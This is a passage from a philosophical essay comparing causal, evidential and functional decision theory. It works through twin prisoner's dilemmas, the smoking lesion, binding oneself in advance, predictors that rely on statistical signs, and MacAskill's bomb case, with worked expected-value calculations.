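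The middle position gives the same answer only if the agent is careful about what she supposes. Say that everyone with the lesion has a rule that chooses smoking and nobody else does, and keep the earlier figures for cancer and for the value of smoking. If she supposes a different rule and reasons back to whether she has the lesion, smoking is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

and not smoking is worth $990,000. If she sets the rule and leaves the lesion as it is, smoking is better by $1,000, whatever her chance of having the lesion. She should therefore treat the change in her rule as an intervention, not as evidence about where the rule came from.

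But if she treats the program on her own machine this way in the twin dilemma, the master copy doesn't change, and neither does her twin's program. To cooperate, she has to set the master copy, even though she may not set the lesion and both are upstream of the program she runs. A reasonable justification is that the master copy is the same program at an earlier stage, whereas the lesion only influences which program she has. The middle position therefore needs a criterion for when two things are the same program, as FDT does, but the file's history can supply it.

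### A copied twin and an independent twin

The middle position and FDT give different advice when two programs agree without a shared history. Suppose an agent plays two prisoner's dilemmas. One is against a twin whose program comes from the same master copy as hers. The other is against an alien whose programmers had no contact with hers but wrote a program that computes the same function. In each game, both players receive the same input, and the agent knows that her opponent's act will match her own.

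When she plays the copied twin, she considers what would happen if the master copy had contained a program that cooperates, and what would happen if it had contained one that defects. The twin's program changes with hers, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. When she plays the alien, a different master copy would have changed only her own program. The alien's choice stays fixed, so she should defect and gain the extra $1,000. FDT recommends cooperating in both games, because it has her suppose that the function she computes had a different output, and both opponents compute that same function.

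| How the agent evaluates her options | Copied twin | Independent twin |
|---|---|---|
| sets her act (CDT) | defect | defect |
| supposes a different master copy | cooperate | defect |
| supposes a different output of the function (FDT) | cooperate | cooperate |
| treats her act as evidence (EDT) | cooperate | cooperate |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of similarity. Agents may share a creation process, as AI systems built from the same base model do, or they may independently arrive at similar solutions to a similar task. The agents in the paper's theory predict their own actions along with the rest of the world and choose roughly as evidential decision theory recommends. Similarity matters to them only because one agent's behaviour gives information about another's, so a copied twin and one that developed independently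 are equally good partners.

The independent twin is a counterexample to Kocurek's suggestion that the contingent reading is enough for FDT's purposes, at least if FDT's advocates want cooperation between species that developed the same decision theory separately. An agent who meets Counterfactual Robustness is certain that she would still run δ if her algorithm output "defect", so when she supposes that it does, she is supposing that δ itself outputs "defect". If she also keeps fixed that the alien runs δ, the alien defects too, and the contingent reading recommends cooperating with both opponents, but her supposition is impossible again.

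### What the comparison assumes

The most important assumption is that the copying history stays fixed while the program changes. "If my program had been different" could also mean that somebody altered the agent's copy after the technicians made the duplicates. The twin's program would then be unchanged, and the agent should defect against both opponents. This is arguably the more natural reading, since on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, worlds that share more of our past generally count as more similar to ours. Schwarz mentions a "backtracking" reading, on which the past would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Crediting Terry Horgan, he thinks this reading can become available when a predictor is highly reliable. When the predictor is less reliable, he finds the ordinary reading much more salient. A defender of the middle position has to choose the backtracking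 reading for the master copy and explain why the agent should use it.

Even if the change comes early, the engineer must still go on to make the same two copies. Suppose she wrote ten candidate programs and duplicated the one that earned the most in trials. If the agent's program had been different, it might have lost the trials, and the other machine might now be running one of the other nine. The agent therefore has to assume that the engineer would have duplicated whatever the master copy contained. This assumption has to be stipulated, because it doesn't follow from her having copied the program.

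The agent may also be unsure whether the programs were copied from a shared master. As with two approximations that might turn out to be the same, a probability just above 0.001 that they were is enough to make cooperating better with the usual payoffs. The two theories therefore disagree only if she is nearly certain that the programs have separate origins, or if defecting would gain her much more than $1,000.

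Supposing that the change happened earlier would still leave the alien unaffected. Even if both species use this program because it did well in competition with others, the competitions were separate, like the selection of accurate calculators on distant planets. The result would change in both places only if a different strategy scored higher in the same game against the same opponents. Which strategy scores higher is a mathematical fact about the game, so supposing it different means supposing something impossible, which the middle position was meant to avoid.

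## What the classification changes in a decision

The classification doesn't matter for predicting what two computers will display. It also doesn't change what an agent should do under evidential decision theory, which depends only on how likely the twin is to cooperate given each of the agent's options.

CDT, EDT and FDT also agree when the agent's act correlates only with its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that conditioning on the act, setting the act and setting the function's output then all give the same expected value. For example, an agent choosing an umbrella, with no twin or predictor involved, would make the same choice under all three theories.

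The classification matters to CDT and FDT agents when something else correlates with their act. They count some correlations and ignore others when they compare their options, so they have to classify the correlations first.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Suppose the agent classifies the link with her twin as an ordinary common cause and holds the twin's act fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability q, her options are worth

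Cooperate: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = q × $1,000,000

Defect: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting is $1,000 better for every q, so she doesn't even need to estimate it.

Now suppose that she lets the twin's act vary with her own, and that the twin matches her choice with probability r, whichever choice it is. Then

Cooperate: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $0 = r × $1,000,000

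Defect: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better when r × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, which means that r is above 0.5005.

| Probability of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the top row the twin's act is independent of hers, and defecting is better by the same $1,000 as before.

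The twin may match one of the agent's choices more reliably than the other. Lewis's threshold applies to the average of the probability of a match if she cooperates and the probability of a match if she defects. An opponent who always cooperates matches her every time she cooperates and never when she defects. The average is then 0.5, so she should defect on either calculation.

The threshold also rises with the gain from defecting. If defecting gained her $400,000 instead of $1,000, the average would have to exceed 0.7. Below the threshold, as Lewis noted, taking the money is rational on every conception of rationality, so the classification makes no difference. He still thought the disagreement mattered, because he considered prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

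One criticism of CDT is that it values options at amounts the agent shouldn't expect to receive. If she is 99% sure that her exact twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But an agent who cooperates with an exact twin always gets $1,000,000, because the twin cooperates too. A causal theorist can reply that the figures only rank the options and aren't forecasts. That reply is consistent, but it means the agent ranks her options by amounts she knows she won't receive.

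Causal theorists also appeal to dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option if another is better whatever the rest of the world is like. Defecting dominates cooperating if the twin's act is part of the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, each theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. Cooperating dominates if one holds fixed that the twins match. In the lesion problem, not smoking "dominates" smoking if one uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Dominance therefore can't show which classification is right, because one has to classify the twin's act before applying the principle.

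### The smoking lesion

Renaming the parts of a model of Newcomb's problem turns it into a model of the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the idea to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, replace the agent's predisposition with the lesion, the prediction with cancer, the full box with survival, and taking both boxes with smoking. The probabilities and payoffs stay the same.

An EDT agent can therefore reuse her calculation, and she doesn't smoke. A CDT agent can reuse her graph, and she smokes for the same reason that she takes both boxes. Only an FDT agent has to draw a new graph, with no arrow from her function's output to the cancer. If c is the probability of fatal cancer, her options are then worth

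Smoke: (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Do not smoke: (1 − c) × $1,000,000

This calculation is the same as the one for a twin whose act stays fixed, except that survival replaces the twin's cooperation. Everything else in the two problems is the same, so the missing arrow accounts for the entire difference between FDT's verdicts.

In their formal treatment, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to describe how the lesion makes people smoke. They suppose that it changes people's preferences, so that someone with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and someone without it values smoking at −$1. Different preferences are different inputs to FDT, so the graph has two logical nodes, and the lesion determines which one controls the agent's act. The agent can't tell which preferences she has. When an agent with the lesion deliberates, she sets the node for a person who likes smoking, and this node controls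 her act only if she has the lesion. If she assigns probability p to having the lesion, smoking is better by p × $1,000, or $200 if p is 0.2. She still treats the lesion as fixed, even though it is a common cause that selects the calculation she performs.

However, they consider the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers stop using it. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. It is also unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. EDT has a further defence if the lesion works by producing a craving that the agent can feel. Once she notices the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The craving screens off the act from the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke.

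A problem from Soares and Fallenstein keeps the contrast without these faults. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest blackmailer, who predicts people accurately and knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying is perfect evidence that she has no termites. Under EDT, she therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. Noticing her own desires doesn't change this, because the correlation doesn't depend on any hidden desire. But paying can't remove termites. If the probability of termites is t before any letter arrives, people who would pay lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and people who would refuse lose t × $1,000,000. Refusing is better by (1 − t)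 × $1,000.

Both CDT and FDT recommend refusing. In an FDT agent's graph, her function's output affects the prediction and whether she gets a letter, but not the termites. As with Drescher's digit of π, her decision and the termites are correlated only because she has seen a common effect of both. Leaving out the arrow is much easier to justify here, because termites are physical and were in the house before anyone wrote the letter.

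### Binding oneself in advance

When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he asked people who take one box how it differs from cases like the smoking lesion. If they would leave $1,000 behind when they can't affect the million, why wouldn't they also give up smoking when they can't affect the cancer? Yudkowsky answered with an early version of the test in which a CDT agent is offered binding commitments. This test relies only on ordinary causation.

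His comparison case uses chewing gum instead of smoking, since readers know that smoking causes cancer. In this case, a gene makes people like gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses.

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Does not have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

If 95% of chewers and 5% of other people have the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with about 15% of the others. But chewing gum reduces everyone's risk. A CDT agent has no reason to resolve never to chew gum, however early she could do so, because abstaining would raise her own risk by 3 or 10 percentage points.

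However, she would want to resolve to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because this would raise her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the same resolution can only cost her $1,000.

The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way if the twin is a copy. If the agent resolves to cooperate before the technicians copy her, both copies will have the resolution, and each will get $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 that two unbound CDT agents would get. A resolution made a minute after the copying affects only the agent who makes it and costs her $1,000.

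| When she can bind herself | Take one box | Cooperate with the copy | Give up gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the prediction or copying | gains $979,000 | gains $999,000 | raises her risk |
| after the prediction or copying | loses $1,000 | loses $1,000 | raises her risk |

The resolution must be part of what the technicians copy. If the original only signed a contract that penalised her for defecting, her copy could defect and take $1,001,000, and the original would get nothing.

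The test shows that Newcomb's problem and the gum case differ in a way that a causal theorist should recognise. But it is about what an agent should do before the prediction or the copying. It doesn't follow that she should take one box or cooperate afterwards, when her act can no longer have the effect that made resolving to do so worthwhile.

The test doesn't support a logical node either, because it separates cases by their physical history, as the ordinary common-cause account does. It puts the alien whose program was written independently in the same group as the gum, because no resolution the agent makes can affect either one.

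Yudkowsky and Soares use the timing as an objection to CDT. By CDT's own standard, an agent should arrange to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind but keep following it in those that have already begun. They think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They also note that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and sometimes money, whereas an FDT agent acts the same way without having to bind herself. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way.

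Schwarz agrees that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so, and calls this uncontroversial. But he points out that she would turn her future self into an automaton that no longer makes a decision. It can be worth becoming an automaton that takes one box even if a person who still has a choice should take both. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that taking one box is rational because committing to it beforehand is worthwhile.

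The option of binding oneself in advance doesn't excuse CDT completely, because an agent may have no way to do so. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. They were defending standard decision theory in cases where it recommends a disastrous sequence of acts, but a causal theorist could say the same about the twins. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, two CDT agents who miss out on $999,000 each can't blame the loss only on being unable to commit themselves.

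### A predictor who relies on a statistical sign

FDT's distinction between predictors and lesions has a drawback. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill notes that a predictor doesn't have to model anybody's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor just finds out where the agent is from. Or perhaps the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it behind.

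MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory (FDT) treats the link between the prediction and the act in these cases as only a statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. FDT would then agree with causal decision theory in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated FDT in the first place.

Demski suggests that defenders of FDT could accept that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, as Levinstein and Soares do for the predictor who looks at eye colour. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal. People who want to take one box don't usually ask first whether the predictor ran a simulation.

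The example is less damaging than it seems, because EDT gives the same advice to an agent who knows where she is from. Suppose half the players are Scottish, 80% of Scots and 20% of English people take one box, and the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and no one else. For a player who doesn't know her own nationality, the box is full with probability 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. EDT values these options at $800,000 and $201,000. But a player who knows the predictor's rule and that she is Scottish is certain the box is full. Taking both boxes then gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so EDT also recommends taking both.

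EDT and FDT therefore disagree only if the agent doesn't know which sign the predictor uses or whether she has it. The precommitment test supports FDT in the nationality case, because an English person can't become Scottish by resolving to take one box. For an agent who doesn't know how she came to have the sign, there is a principled reason to treat nationality like the lesion.

An agent who knows the predictor's record but not the method should usually take one box under FDT anyway. Say she gives probability m to the hypothesis that the predictor models her reasoning with 99% accuracy, and otherwise treats the prediction as fixed. Taking one box is then better by

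m × $979,000 − (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $980,000 − $1,000,

which is positive when m is above about 0.001. FDT recommends taking both boxes only when she is nearly sure that the predictor uses nothing but a sign, or when the small box holds much more than $1,000. This answers much of the practical worry, but MacAskill can still say that the agent shouldn't have to care about the predictor's method at all.

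### A lesion that gradually becomes a predictor

MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates statistical regularities from predictions, so FDT's advice will change abruptly for no good reason. He imagines a physical process that, like a lesion, influences both whether a person takes one box and whether the opaque box contains money. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then changes the story so that another agent examines the process, works out whether it will lead the person to take one box, and puts the money in if so. Because this agent is making a prediction, he expects defenders of FDT to recommend taking one box. It seems arbitrary for the advice to depend on whether the influence passes through another agent.

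A defender of FDT can deny that the advice changes. If the other agent looks only at the process, and the process doesn't include the person's reasoning, then a different output from the person's function wouldn't change what the other agent sees. FDT should therefore recommend taking both boxes in each version. If the process does include the person's reasoning, FDT should recommend taking one box, whether an agent or a simple machine reads it.

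MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases in which the process itself grows more complicated until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between must switch its recommendation.

Advice can switch at a point without any problem if the options are equally good there, as they are in the twin dilemma when the probability of a match passes 0.5005 and EDT changes from defecting to cooperating. FDT's switch is different if a graph must either have an arrow or lack one, because the relative value of the options jumps. With a process that is 99% accurate throughout the series, adding the arrow changes the value of taking one box, relative to taking both, from −$1,000 to $979,000.

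The jump remains even if, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold, an imperfect model weakens the dependence, because the process can stay equally accurate while its inner workings change. To remove it, FDT would need a dependence that grows gradually as the process responds to more of the considerations that the agent responds to, but the formula has no variable for this.

The values CDT assigns can also jump. In a puzzle by Nick Bostrom that Yudkowsky describes, the predictor may already have filled the box or may be waiting to see what the agent does. If the predictor waits, everybody agrees that the agent should take one box. Under CDT, moving the filling from a second before the choice to a second after it therefore changes the value of taking one box, relative to taking both, from −$1,000 to $999,000. Causal theorists can accept this jump because causation is a real difference between the cases,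 and they can say exactly when the causation begins. Functional decision theorists can't yet defend their own jump in the same way, because they can't say where in MacAskill's series the dependence begins.

### Procreation and the bomb

FDT can also connect an agent's choice with choices made long before her birth. In a case he calls Procreation, Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children. She knows that children would make her life miserable, but she values existing, even miserably. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she might well not exist.

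Suppose she values a life without children at 100, a life with children at 80 and never having existed at 0. Let s be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended staying childless. Under FDT, having children is worth 80 and staying childless is worth (1 − s) × 100, so FDT recommends having children whenever s is above 0.2. A CDT agent in the same position knows that she exists whatever she does, so she stays childless and has the life she values at 100.

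A commenter replied to Schwarz that the case is inconsistent. Each father had children only because his own father had faced the same choice. The first ancestor had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and nobody after him would have existed. Schwarz answered that he meant the links between generations to be only probable, which makes the case possible, and that he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it.

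The regress makes the case less likely. In FDT's formula, father and daughter share a logical node only if they have the same evidence, so the father must also have believed that his own father followed FDT in the same choice. The line must therefore start with someone who had children for another reason or was wrong about his own father. But a single mistaken ancestor could put every later generation in the position that Schwarz describes.

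A more extreme case in MacAskill's critique involves no ancestors. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated her, predicted that she would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left. Had the prediction been "left", there would have been no bomb and she could have saved $100. FDT recommends the left box, because if her function output "left", the simulation would have done so too.

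Before the prediction, an agent who values her life at $10 million benefits from being disposed to take the left box, because the risk of death costs her an expected 10⁻¹⁷ dollars and she avoids a $100 charge. After the prediction, when she can see the bomb, taking the left box means certain death. MacAskill argues that an agent who is certain of the result of each option should choose the option with the best result.

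These cases count against FDT as a whole, but not clearly against logical dependence, because they also depend on how FDT handles observations. FDT chooses a node instead of updating on what the agent sees. A theory could include the logical node and still require the agent to hold fixed whatever she has observed. She would then pay the $100 because she can see the bomb, and stay childless because she knows that she exists, but she would still cooperate with a twin whose choice she hasn't seen. Someone who finds the bomb case decisive can therefore accept FDT's classification of the twins and reject its treatment of observations.

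### Agents who care about their twins

Schwarz thinks a better way to design agents who cooperate is to change what they want. In his version of the twin dilemma, a CDT agent who cares as much about her clone's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent.

With the usual payoffs, very little concern is enough. Whatever the twin does, the agent's cooperation gives the twin an extra $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. If she values each of the twin's dollars at w of her own, cooperating is better by

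w × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so w only has to exceed 0.001. She doesn't need to estimate the probability of a match or decide why the programs agree. She will cooperate with a copy, an approximate copy and the alien alike, and the classification no longer affects her choice.

Schwarz adds that a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never occur.

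This is a sensible proposal for a designer, but it changes the problem. In the twin dilemma, the agent wants money only for herself, and Schwarz still says she should defect. He admits that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives in a world like ours if they followed FDT. Caring also leaves an agent open to exploitation, because she cooperates even with a program that always defects. She then gets nothing, while the program's owner gets $1,001,000. An FDT agent who knows that she faces such a program defects.

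### One decision in two places

The intuition to cooperate is strong when the twins are exact copies of a deterministic program in identical simulated rooms. Suppose each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. If each room has a whiteboard, whatever one copy writes on its board will also appear on the other's, so a copy that wants a message on the other board only has to write it on its own.

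Leslie (1991) made a similar argument about an exact double in another half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he needs only to throw a stone in his own half. He called this "quasi-causing", which he distinguished from true causation but considered just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. He thought Lewis had hinted at such conclusions but hadn't accepted how strong his own points were.

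A causal theorist can agree that the double will certainly throw a stone and still deny that Leslie's throw causes the double's. If somebody held Leslie's arm, the double would still throw. Their throws are guaranteed to match only while nothing interferes with either of them, as we would expect if both throws come from matching earlier states.

One defender of FDT reads the case differently and thinks it is a mistake to ask how one copy controls the other. When two bodies run the same mind and have had the same experiences, he sees no further fact about which of them is "you", and takes the word to refer to both. On his view, when you decide, you make one decision that happens in both places, rather than two correlated decisions.

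On this reading, the agent has no separate twin whose choice she can hold fixed, so she can have either $1,000,000 in each room or $1,000 in each room. Even a CDT agent could cooperate if she counted what happens in both rooms as a single act. The copying still explains how one mind ended up in two rooms, but no longer gives her a reason to treat the other copy's choice as settled independently of hers.

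This goes further than saying that an agent doesn't know which copy she is. That uncertainty can lead a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses a simulation and the agent cares only about the money the real person receives. If she gives probability 0.5 to being the simulation, taking one box has a 0.5 chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain and a 0.5 chance of costing $1,000, so its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of taking both. But the uncertainty gives her no reason to cooperate in the twin dilemma when each copy wants money only for itself, because CDT values defecting at $1,000 more for whichever copy she is.

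A causal theorist can object that there are still two acts, however many people there are. A technician could jam one machine without affecting the other, so a causal graph needs a variable for each act. The theorist is right about the graph, so the remaining disagreement is about which of these variables an agent sets when she decides. A physical description of the two rooms does not answer that.

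The one-decision reading also applies only to exact copies. If one copy sees a red hat and the other a blue one, their experiences differ, and they may soon write different things on their whiteboards. The same defender therefore distinguishes a whole person from her decision algorithm, the much smaller part of her that compares options in a simple game. Two people might draw different pictures but do the same calculation in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together, though either can safely catch a hare alone. In his view, neither person controls the other, because the algorithm they share governs both. For agents who aren't exact copies, this brings back FDT's function with many instances, and the problem of deciding which people or machines compute it.
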